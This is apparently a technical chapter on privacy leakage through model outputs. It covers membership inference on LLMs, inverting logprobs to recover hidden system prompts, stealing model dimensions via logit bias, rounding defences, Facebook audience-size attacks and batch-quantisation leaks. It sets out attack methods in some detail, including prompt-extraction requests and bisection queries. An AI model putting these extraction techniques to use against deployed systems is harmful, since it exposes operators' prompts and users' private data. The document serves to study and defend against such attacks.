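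Clean tests give much weaker results for ordinary pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used models whose developers had published the training data, its shuffled order and copies of the model saved during training. Texts the model trained on just before a copy was saved are members, and texts that came after are non-members. Because the order was shuffled, the two groups are alike. Blind classifiers did no better than chance on this split. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the individual weights) also did no better than chance, as measured by AUC. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacks found between 0.6% and 2.5% of members.

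A more powerful attack can do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters so that they could run the likelihood-ratio attack properly. It clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when training followed the usual recipe of one pass over a large dataset. Of the 1,000 texts that it rated most likely to be members of one model's training set, 713 were. The pool held about 7 million members and as many non-members, so the true-positive rate was 0.01% and the false-positive rate was 0.004%. Although the attack detected these 713 texts, Hayes and colleagues couldn't make the model reproduce any of them with a meaningful probability.

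The single pass is probably a large part of the reason. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that a text leaves little trace when the model trains on it only once, among a huge number of others. They add that members and non-members often share so much wording that the distinction between them blurs. Hayes and colleagues' results fit the first explanation, since ten passes over the same data raised the AUC for one model from 0.57 to 0.80.

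Some training data is also much easier to detect than average scores suggest. Shi and colleagues tested 18 attacks on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best reached an average AUC of only 0.68. Yet for GSM8K, a purpose-built collection of school mathematics problems, several attacks came close to a perfect 1.0 on the largest model. Some texts that occurred more often in the training data were harder to detect, so repetition doesn't explain the difference. Outside researchers can't run such controlled tests on a commercial model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

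### Fine-tuned models leak far more

Many organisations *fine-tune* an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. This means training the model further on their own, much smaller dataset, often in several passes. A clinic or a law firm is more likely to do this, and the evidence of leakage from fine-tuned models is strong.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a method that needs no shadow models. It uses the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model usually still gives the correct token a higher probability than the original model did. The score is the total increase in log-probability at these places divided by the total decrease. If the increases total 6 and the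 decreases 2, the score is 3. A high score suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for three passes, this found 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% and 14.0% at 0.1%. The best earlier attack managed 17.5% and 1.8%. How developers fine-tune matters as much as whether they do. They can update all of the model's weights or use LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. Ilić and colleagues compared the two on a set of news articles:

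| Model | Members found, all weights updated | Members found, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

All these rates are measured at a 1% false positive rate, so random guessing would find 1% of members. However, LoRA does not guarantee safety. On a different set of news texts, the attack found 46.7% of members for Llama-2-7B even with LoRA.

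The attacker in these tests had the log-probability of every token in the candidate text from both the fine-tuned model and the public model it was built on. An assistant that shows one percentage beside each answer reveals much less.

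## Token probabilities, hidden prompts and hidden model details

A full list of token probabilities can reveal information about the training data. It also carries traces of the system prompt and any retrieved files, and these traces are sometimes enough to reconstruct a hidden prompt. Because the same output layer produces every list, someone who compares enough lists can work out how large the model is.

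### Why hidden text changes the probabilities

Most language models are *transformers*, which turn text into probabilities in two stages. A stack of layers first condenses all the tokens so far into the *hidden state*, a list of usually a few thousand numbers. An output layer then converts the hidden state into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Hidden text and the user's question enter the first stage as a single sequence, so changing a word in either changes the hidden state.

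Most of the resulting changes are too small to alter the answer. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. A standard measure of the difference, which gives most weight to likely tokens, can fall to zero far from the replaced word, but comparing the binary digits of the probabilities still showed differences. Much of the trace of the replacement was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in an answer.

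### Recovering a hidden prompt

*Language model inversion* means working out hidden text from a model's outputs. Morris and colleagues ran 2.33 million instructions through Llama 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters, and recorded the probability of each of the 32,000 possible next tokens. They then trained a smaller model to reconstruct the instruction from those probabilities alone. On instructions they had held back from training, it recovered 26.6% word for word, and 23.4% for the chat version of Llama 2.

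Many of the other attempts came close. The token F1 score was 78% for the basic model and 76% for the chat version. This score combines the share of recovered tokens that were in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that the inverter recovered. The inverter did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and exactly recovered 8.2% of programming requests to the chat version.

An attacker could also ask the model to repeat its prompt. Morris and colleagues tried 20 such requests. The best one extracted 36.5% of prompts exactly from the basic model, more than the inverter did. None extracted an exact prompt from the chat version, which had instructions to keep its prompt secret. The inverter worked almost as well on the chat version as on the basic model, so a prompt can leak through a model's probabilities even when the model doesn't reveal it in its text.

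*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved the attack by using the probabilities at up to 64 successive tokens of the answer instead of just the first. This helps because models tend to echo or paraphrase their prompt as they answer. In one example, the inverter could identify the hidden word "afraid" only after several tokens, when the model wrote "fear". The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly.

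| Target model | Kind of prompt | Best earlier inverter | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | General instructions | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Programming requests | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Conversational requests | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | General instructions | not tested | 32.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Programming requests | not tested | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Conversational requests | not tested | 5.1% |

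The Llama 3 tests used only 32 tokens of each answer, which explains part of the gap between the two models. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training explains much of the rest.

System prompts were much harder to recover. F1 scores on two collections were 38% and 34%, rising to 51% and 44% after further training on 50 examples from each. That is enough to reveal what a system prompt is about, but not its exact wording. Morris and colleagues worked with at most 64 tokens, far fewer than many real system prompts contain.

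The attacker also needs many outputs from the target model to train the inverter. An inverter trained on Llama 2 scored only 38% on Mistral, another company's model, while a method that used only the answer text scored 61%. The risk is therefore greatest for operators who run a publicly available model, because an attacker can run the same model privately to generate the training data.

Few interfaces return every probability, but many have let users reconstruct them through *logit bias*, a setting that adds a number the user chooses to a token's logit. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 6.0 and another has 2.5. The second token becomes the most likely once the user adds slightly more than 3.5, which is the gap between the two logits. Morris and colleagues find the gap by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, which works even if the interface returns only text. Each query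 reveals one bit, which is whether the second token became the most likely. At 16 bits of precision, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take about 512,000 queries.

### What a one-word answer reveals about an image

A few probabilities may be enough for an attacker who wants one fact rather than the whole input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave images to three public models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was in the picture. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict other features of the image from the logits for that word.

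Some images were computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and others were ordinary photographs. In the drawn scenes, one probe predicted whether the object in question was large or small. In the photographs, another predicted whether the picture showed a person, although the question was about something else. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models.

| What the probe could use | Object's size | Person in the photo |
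|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 55–56% | 50% |
| Logits for 66 to 82 tokens | 72–81% | 73–84% |
| Only the 20 highest logits for each image | 66–71% | 58–62% |
| The best layer's full hidden state | 83–89% | 93–94% |

The row for the 20 highest logits is the most realistic, since many commercial interfaces expose about that many. In the row above it, the probes used the same tokens for every image, including some that would often fall outside the top 20. When Fedzechkina and colleagues varied the amount of training data on two of the drawn-scene tasks, the probes beat chance with as few as 100 queries and improved little beyond about 5,000.

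People who upload an image already know what is in it, so this leak matters only if somebody else sees the logits. A hospital service that answered yes-or-no questions about stored scans, and returned logprobs with each answer, could expose patients this way. A single percentage would again reveal much less, because it depends mainly on the logits for "yes" and "no", which revealed almost nothing about the rest of the picture.

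### Counting the hidden dimensions

Probabilities can also expose the model itself. The output layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token. If the hidden state h has d numbers and the vocabulary has v tokens, W has v rows and d columns, and the logits are

ℓ = W · h

The number d, called the *hidden dimension*, is much smaller than v. One version of Llama, for example, has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. The model therefore turns a short list of numbers into a long one, so the numbers in the long list cannot all vary independently.

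Take a toy model with two hidden dimensions and five tokens, A to E, whose weights are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 3). To get a token's logit, multiply its first weight by the first hidden number, multiply its second weight by the second hidden number, and add the results. Three prompts might produce these values:

| Prompt | Hidden state | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
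| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

A user who sees only the five logits can notice that the third row is twice the first row minus the second. Any further row would also be a combination of the first two. The *rank* of the table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, so the user has found the hidden dimension without seeing a hidden state or a weight.

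The user can also predict some logits without requesting them. In every row, C equals A + B, D equals 2A − B and E equals 3B − A, so two logits determine the other three. Nazir and colleagues used the same kind of relationship to reduce the number of probabilities needed for inversion. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that an attacker would need about 4,600 probabilities per token of the answer instead of all 100,277.

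Interfaces return logprobs rather than logits, but this makes little difference. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit in a row, and that amount cancels when the user subtracts one token's logprob from another's. The differences from A are −2, 1, 2 and −3 for prompt 1, 1, 2, −1 and 4 for prompt 2, and −5, 0, 5 and −10 for prompt 3. The third row is again twice the first row minus the second.

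Real outputs contain small numerical errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. Attackers instead use singular value decomposition, which measures how strongly the data varies in each independent direction. The first d values are large and the rest drop sharply to the level of the errors, so attackers can find d by counting the values before the drop.

### The attacks of 2024

Two teams independently used this argument on commercial models in early 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first tested it on six public models. For five of them, the estimate was within 1 of the true hidden dimension. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model barely used the other 11 dimensions.

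OpenAI's interface at the time returned the five highest logprobs and accepted a logit bias. A user could add a large bias to four tokens to lift them into the top five, alongside the token that ranked first without the bias. The user could then subtract the bias to find the gap between each of the four tokens and that one. Getting four gaps per query was far faster than repeated halving. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models.

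| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the weights of the output layer, but only up to a linear transformation. In the toy model, doubling every weight and halving every hidden state would leave the logits unchanged, so no outsider can tell the two versions apart. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow this uncertainty. Many models scale their hidden states to a fixed length, which places the logits on the surface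 of an ellipsoid. Fitting that surface leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, the second team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they estimated cost less than $1,000. The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count. That guess is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it publicly. They also said that models of this width usually have about 7 billion parameters, or more if only part of the model is active for each token.

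It is unclear how much harm this leak does. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer, and they knew of no way to extend the attack to deeper layers, where the calculations are no longer linear. Finlayson and colleagues argued that the leak is useful to customers, who can use it to detect updates that a provider would rather make quietly. The set of logits that a model can produce works as a signature. If the logits change while the signature stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model.

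### How providers responded

The Carlini team warned providers in December 2023. According to its blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted using logit bias and logprobs together. One user noticed the change and reported in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs.

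This increased the number of queries the attack needs but did not rule it out. An attacker can still adjust the bias and see which token the model outputs. The best method of this kind that Carlini and colleagues found needs 3.7 queries per logit, up from a quarter of a query. Providers that never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable to the attack. OpenAI still documents the setting for some of its models.

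### NightVision

Many providers went further and now reveal only the logprob of each token the model writes. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) present NightVision, an attack that uses these logprobs and the response time to estimate the hidden dimension, the number of layers (the *depth*) and the total number of parameters. It uses neither logit bias nor a list of top tokens.

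The difficulty is that a user cannot choose which logprobs to see. To count dimensions, NightVision needs logprobs for the same tokens after many different prompts, so it proceeds as follows:

1. Search for prompts that leave the model very unsure what comes next. Short strings of random characters from different scripts work well.
2. Send each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times, at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, and record each token with its logprob.
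3. Discard prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared after every remaining prompt.
4. Calculate the rank of the resulting table, as in the earlier attacks.

The table must have more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions. With too few samples, the estimate is too low, as it was for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose true dimension is 4,096. Even with enough samples, the drop is gradual, which makes it harder to locate.

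NightVision gets the depth from timing. In each layer, the model relates every token of the input to the others, so on long inputs the response time grows with the square of the length. Ellis and colleagues use the approximation

T ≈ β · L · n² · d + α

where T is the time, L the number of layers, n the input length and d the hidden dimension. They find the constants β and α from models of known size and then solve for L. To estimate the parameter count, they combine L and d with the typical proportions of a Llama-style model.

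Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 public models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12, but off by 49–64% for the hardest ones. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even when calculated from the true hidden dimension. For a 10-billion-parameter model, an error of that size would give an estimate of about 5 or 15 billion. Errors often exceeded 100% for smaller models, because reading the input doesn't account for most of their response time.

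The attack is also expensive, typically needing about 400 billion tokens per model and costing 12 to 190 times as much as Carlini and colleagues' attack. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, it would cost $40,000. The researchers ran the models themselves, so they did not face a commercial provider's usage limits or response times that vary with other customers' use.

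## Decimal precision and rounding

Many of the attacks so far rely on several digits of each score, so showing fewer digits is an obvious defence. It is easy to implement, requires no change to the model, and few users would miss the digits. The clinic's manager could show 71% or 70% instead of 71.2%. How much that protects Weller depends on what Ana wants to know and whether she can change the unrounded score.

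### Displayed digits and stored digits

Computers store a score in a floating-point format, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a significand that holds its digits. In the common 64-bit format, these take 1, 11 and 52 bits, as *Are We There Yet?* (2021) explains. Language models often use shorter formats to save memory and time. For example, BF16 has 16 bits, with only 7 for the significand.

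The number of digits an interface displays is chosen separately from the format used to store the number. BF16 has only 128 values between 0.5 and 1, spaced 1/256 apart, so it stores a probability of 0.738 as 0.73828125. An interface could print all eight decimals, but the first three already determine the last five. From here on, "rounding" means showing fewer digits without changing the underlying calculation.

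Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that the commercial platform BigML gave confidence scores to five decimal places, while Amazon gave them to 16 significant digits.

### The case for rounding

Rounding can't make a leak worse. The stronger claim, that it closes the leak, needs three premises:

1. A rounded score has fewer possible values, so each reply can carry fewer bits.
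2. The secret takes more bits than the replies can carry.
3. The user cannot recover the missing digits by asking more questions.

The first premise follows from the limit on channel capacity. The second is true of only some secrets. Whether the third is true depends on how much the user can control the number before the system rounds it.

### Copying a model takes many bits

Tramèr and colleagues recovered the hidden weights of models with school algebra. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a classifier that chooses between two classes. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it computes

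p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

where w₁, w₂ and b are the secret weights. An attacker who sees p can undo the exponential:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Each reply therefore gives one linear equation, and three equations are enough to find three unknowns. Suppose the weights are w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = −0.5 and b = 0.3. The attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets scores of 0.574443, 0.750260 and 0.450166. The left-hand side of the equation comes to 0.3, 1.1 and −0.2. The first value is b, and subtracting it from the other two gives w₁ and w₂. Rounding the scores spoils the result only gradually:

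| Decimals shown | Scores | w₁ | w₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.574443, 0.750260, 0.450166 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.57, 0.75, 0.45 | 0.82 | −0.48 | 0.28 |
| One | 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.41 | 0.41 |

Copying a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however many records its owner trained it on. On a range of public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy matched its original on all the inputs they tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than 10 cents.

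In a repeat of the experiment on models with more than two classes, rounding the scores to five or four decimals had no effect, so BigML's five decimals gave no protection. Rounding to three or two decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from the class labels alone.

Determining the three weights in the example to 16 bits each takes 48 bits of information. Three two-decimal scores carry at most 20 bits, so the second premise holds for three replies, but it fails once the attacker has eight. With one decimal the attacker needs at least 14 replies, and with bare labels at least 48. Rounding a model's scores therefore increases the number of queries needed to copy it, and the provider has to judge whether the extra queries would deter anyone.

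Decision trees gave a less uniform result. Every input that reaches the same end point of a tree, or leaf, gets the same confidence score, so the attack uses the score to identify the leaf. It changes one input at a time and checks for a new score, which shows that the input has crossed a branching point. If rounding gives two neighbouring leaves the same score, the attacker misses the branch between them.

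For two of the classification trees that Tramèr and colleagues copied, rounding didn't weaken the attack until the scores had only two decimals. For the other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals weakened it severely. Rounding made no difference for trees that predict a quantity, such as a price, because every leaf gave a different prediction. To tell whether rounding will protect a tree, a provider has to check how many leaves share a score after rounding, not just the number of decimals.

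### Membership takes one bit

Whether Weller's record was in the training set is a single bit of information, and even a one-decimal score can carry up to 3.5 bits. Shokri and colleagues tested rounding against their shadow-model attack on two neural networks with 100 classes each, one trained on shopping records and the other on the Texas hospital stays. The table gives the share of records that the attack correctly classified as in or out of the training set, where guessing would get 50%.

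| What the model returned | Shopping records | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, unrounded | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| The most likely class, no score | 66% | 73% |

Rounding the scores to one decimal instead of three weakened the attack by three percentage points on the shopping records and two on the hospital stays. Removing the scores altogether weakened it far more. Rounding probably had little effect because the network's scores for members and non-members differed by tenths, not thousandths. If training raises a record's score from 0.6 to 0.9, one decimal is enough to show the whole change.

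A later experiment found a larger effect. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Use the Spear as a Shield*, cut scores to three decimal places and found that the attack worked just as well. Cutting them to two lowered its accuracy from 76.0% to 60.0% on shopping records and from 63.7% to 58.3% on images. They called this a slight improvement, which understates the shopping result, since the attack lost about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The image result is hard to interpret because that test had 10,000 members and 5,000 non-members. Answering "member" every time would have been 66.7% accurate, which is better than the attack did with or without rounding.

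The two shopping experiments used different networks and attacks, so they don't give a single figure for how much protection rounding to two decimals provides. Xue and colleagues' attack was also weaker to begin with, at 76% against 92%, and it may have relied on smaller differences that rounding could erase. Both teams found that rounding to three decimals gives no protection.

### Scores close to 1

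Average accuracy also hides the case in which rounding works best. The likelihood-ratio attack described earlier compares the scores of models trained with and without a record, after converting each score p to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), as in the equation above. Suppose a classifier gives an easy X-ray a score of 0.9991 if it never trained on it and 0.99999 if it did. The corresponding φ values are 7.0 and 11.5. If the φ values for each group of models form a bell curve around these points with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 0.99999 is about 25,000 times as likely from a model that trained on the X-ray as from one that did not.

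Rounded to two decimals, both scores appear as 1.00, as does any score of 0.995 or higher. The attacker learns only that φ is at least 5.3. Practically all the models trained on the X-ray meet that threshold, but so do about 96% of the others, so the ratio falls from 25,000 to 1.05, which leaves almost no evidence that the X-ray was in the training data.

Rounding does not protect Weller's record in the same way. In the earlier example his score was 99%, and models trained without his record averaged a φ of 2.0, or about 88%. These scores still differ when rounded to two decimals, and even to one decimal, where they become 1.0 and 0.9. With one decimal, the likelihood ratio falls from 27 to 5.7, so Ana, who started at 10%, would raise her estimate to 39% instead of 75%. Rounding protects the patients whose displayed score is the same whether or not the model trained on their records.

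The effect of rounding also depends on whether the interface rounds probabilities or their logarithms (logprobs). If the X-ray classifier has two classes and returns logprobs, the less likely class has a logprob of about −7.0 in one case and −11.5 in the other. These values would still be far apart after rounding to whole numbers.

### Recovering the hidden digits

The third premise fails if the user can shift the hidden number by known amounts before the system rounds it. Suppose the true score is 0.7374, the display has one decimal, and the user can add any amount to the score. With nothing added, the display reads 0.7, so the score is between 0.65 and 0.75. The user now looks for the smallest addition that tips the display to 0.8, halving the range each time:

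| Amount added | Display | Range that remains for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.725 to 0.75 |
| 0.0125 | 0.7 | 0.725 to 0.7375 |
| 0.01875 | 0.8 | 0.73125 to 0.7375 |
| 0.015625 | 0.8 | 0.734375 to 0.7375 |

Each query shows whether the shifted score has reached 0.75, which halves the range of possible scores. This method is called bisection. After the first query, ten more narrow the score to a range of 0.0001, so rounding only slows the user down.

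Users seldom have a dial marked "add to score", but some interfaces offer a close substitute. Logit bias is one, and the attacks on hidden prompts used it in just this way. In a logistic model, the inputs themselves will do. Take the example model again, with a one-decimal display and x₂ fixed at 0. As the attacker raises x₁, the display changes from 0.6 to 0.7 at x₁ = 0.3988 and from 0.7 to 0.8 at x₁ = 0.9983. At those two points the attacker knows the true scores very precisely, because they must be 0.65 and 0.75. Converting them to 0.6190 and 1.0986 on the φ scale gives

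w₁ = (1.0986 − 0.6190) / (0.9983 − 0.3988) = 0.80

An attacker can recover a weight to two or more decimals from a display that shows only one. The attacker needs about 14 queries to find, to within 0.0001, each value of x₁ at which the displayed number changes. This works only if x₁ is a quantity the attacker can vary smoothly, not a yes-or-no field.

A bare class label is the extreme case of rounding, with a single boundary at 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues used an older search method to find inputs on that boundary for two-class models, and copied the models with about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with full scores. Amazon took a tenth of a second per query, so at that speed the queries would take only a few minutes.

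Random shifts can reveal hidden digits as well as deliberate ones can. Suppose the system adds a new random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to the score of 0.7374 for each query, then rounds to one decimal place. It displays 0.8 in 37.4% of replies and 0.7 in the rest, which averages 0.7374. Without the noise, it would display 0.7 every time and the later digits would stay hidden.

Ana is in a weaker position than these attackers because she doesn't know how far each rewording of her question moves the score, and a new wording may also change which passages the assistant retrieves. Bisection is a proven danger for interfaces with numerical inputs or adjustable settings, but the danger is much less certain for a chat window that shows one percentage.

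### Facebook's rounded audience sizes

The best-documented failure of rounding in a working product comes from advertising. Facebook lets advertisers upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and shows adverts to the people on them who have accounts. It does not reveal who they are, but it used to report roughly how many there were. Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risks with Facebook’s PII-based Targeting*, studied these figures in early 2017. (PII stands for personally identifying information.)

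Facebook never reported a count of active users below 20. It rounded the count in steps of 10 up to 1,000, steps of 100 up to 10,000, and larger steps beyond that. A thousand consecutive requests for the same list returned the same number. The researchers uploaded a series of lists, each with one more person than the last, until the reported size changed, say from 810 to 820. The list just before the change was one person short of the boundary. If adding a particular person to that list raised the figure to 820, that person had an active account.

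The same trick revealed who had visited a website. Website owners can install a Facebook tracker that adds visitors to an audience. The researchers combined this audience with other people until its size was just above a rounding boundary, then excluded one person and checked whether the reported size dropped. They tested this on 40 volunteers, half of whom had visited their test page. The attack correctly identified all 20 non-visitors and 18 of the 20 visitors. The other two visitors used browser extensions that blocked the tracker, so they were never added to the audience.

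Finding phone numbers took more work. Facebook counted a person only once if a list contained both their email address and their phone number. *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising* (Weis, 2019), a talk by a former Facebook employee, describes a simplified version of the attack. The attacker uploads every possible phone number with, for example, a 5 in the first position, pads the list to just below a rounding boundary and adds the target's email address. If the total does not rise, Facebook has already counted that person, so their number starts with 5. Finding a seven-digit number this way takes at most 70 checks. A blog post about the study, *Privacy risks with Facebook’s PII-based targeting* (2018), reports that the real attack took about 20 minutes and found the numbers of all eight French volunteers and 11 of 14 in Boston. Of the three it missed, one had never given Facebook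 a number and two had given several.

Facebook's first repair was to stop reporting sizes for lists that mixed different kinds of personal information. *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook’s targeted advertising*, a follow-up study by Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues with data from early 2018, found that Facebook was also adding noise to the sizes as well as rounding them. The noise depended on the uploaded records, so uploading the same list again gave the same result. But adding invented phone numbers that matched nobody changed the noise without changing the true count. The researchers could therefore collect many noisy readings of the same number and again tell whether one person changed the count.

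The team then found that rounding boundaries also exposed people's attributes. MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences* reported that Facebook withdrew the estimates in response. Weis said in 2019 that an attribute was especially hard to protect because it is "a single bit of information", so limiting queries or adding noise would hardly help without making the feature less useful. AdExchanger's *Facebook is reinstating reach estimates in custom audiences* reported that Facebook eventually restored the estimates with more complex rounding, better detection of misuse, and caps on audiences and requests per account. Facebook said it had never seen anyone exploit the flaw.

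These attackers could change a count by exactly one, which most users of AI systems cannot do. Still, the case shows that fixed rounding can fail to protect a number that users can influence. Facebook tried several repairs, and the last one limited the number of questions as well as the precision of the answers.

### What the last digits reveal

Even digits too small to affect anyone's decision can depend on how a system did its calculation or on what else it was processing at the time.

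*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) uses logprobs to identify the number format of a language model's logits. A coarse format can store only certain values, which lie on a grid. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same amount from each, which moves them all off the grid. Suppose a toy format can store only multiples of 0.25, and a model with three tokens has logits of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. The logprobs are about −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028. None is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 2.778 to each makes them all multiples again.

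Zhang and colleagues searched for such a shift using 20 logprobs from a single request. If the true format had five more binary digits than the one under test, a shift that put the first value on the coarser grid would have only about a 1 in 2⁹⁵ chance of putting the other 19 there too. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

The number format a model uses is a minor secret, though a customer could use it to detect that a provider has quietly switched to lower-precision arithmetic. Rounding would have to be quite coarse to hide it. BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so logprobs with three decimals would probably still show that spacing.

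Low-order digits did more damage to differential privacy, which often works by adding random noise to a result. The proofs assume that the noise can take any real value, but in 2012 the computer scientist Ilya Mironov showed that real software breaks this assumption. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that the usual method starts from one of 2⁵³ random numbers, so the noise can't reach all 2⁶⁴ possible values of the 64-bit format.

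Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds noise to a secret, which is either 0 or 1, and prints 0.0123. If the secret is 0, the noise was 0.0123, which fits in three digits. If the secret is 1, the noise must have been −0.9877, which needs four. The closest values the computer can store, −0.987 and −0.988, would have given 0.013 and 0.012. An attacker who sees this one output therefore knows that the secret is 0. The guarantee fails for every finite ε, because an output that is possible for one secret is impossible for the other.

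*Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) reports that all four general-purpose privacy libraries Mironov examined were vulnerable to the attack. The attack could reconstruct an entire database under certain conditions. Mironov's replacement, the snapping mechanism, counters it partly by rounding the noisy result to a coarse grid. In the example, 0.0123 becomes 0.01, which either secret could have produced. Newer methods also account for these errors, and *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) notes that the privacy framework OpenDP includes some of these methods.

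The last digits can even depend on another user's text. Services process several users' requests together in a *batch* to save time. They may also *quantise* the numbers inside the model, which means converting them to a short format such as whole numbers from 0 to 255. In dynamic quantisation, the system sets the scale for this conversion while it runs:

scale = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

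If quantisation sets its range using the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, one user's text affects the rounding of another's. Suppose an attacker's request produces an internal value of 0.37. If the batch ranges from −1 to 1, quantisation rounds the value to 0.3686. If another user's text raises the maximum to 3, the value is rounded to 0.3765 instead. The difference carries through the remaining layers and slightly changes the attacker's logprobs.

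Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, turned this into an attack. The attacker's request shares a batch with the victim's, and the attacker records the logprob of the top token in their own output. They then run the same request on a copy of the model, batching it with different candidates for the victim's token until the logprob matches the recorded value to within 0.000001. On three small models with 1 million to 135 million parameters, this recovered 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens. The two general-purpose models needed about 1,000 to 1,300 candidates per token, compared with about 25,000 for a random search.

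Those success rates cover only runs that finished within four hours. Most runs on the general-purpose models did, but only 12 of 100 finished when the smallest model, trained on children's stories, had to recover encyclopedia text. The batches also held only two requests, and a commercial service is much noisier. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to one 20 times with randomness switched off, the logprobs varied between replies. They have shown that the leak exists, but not that anyone could use it against a busy service.

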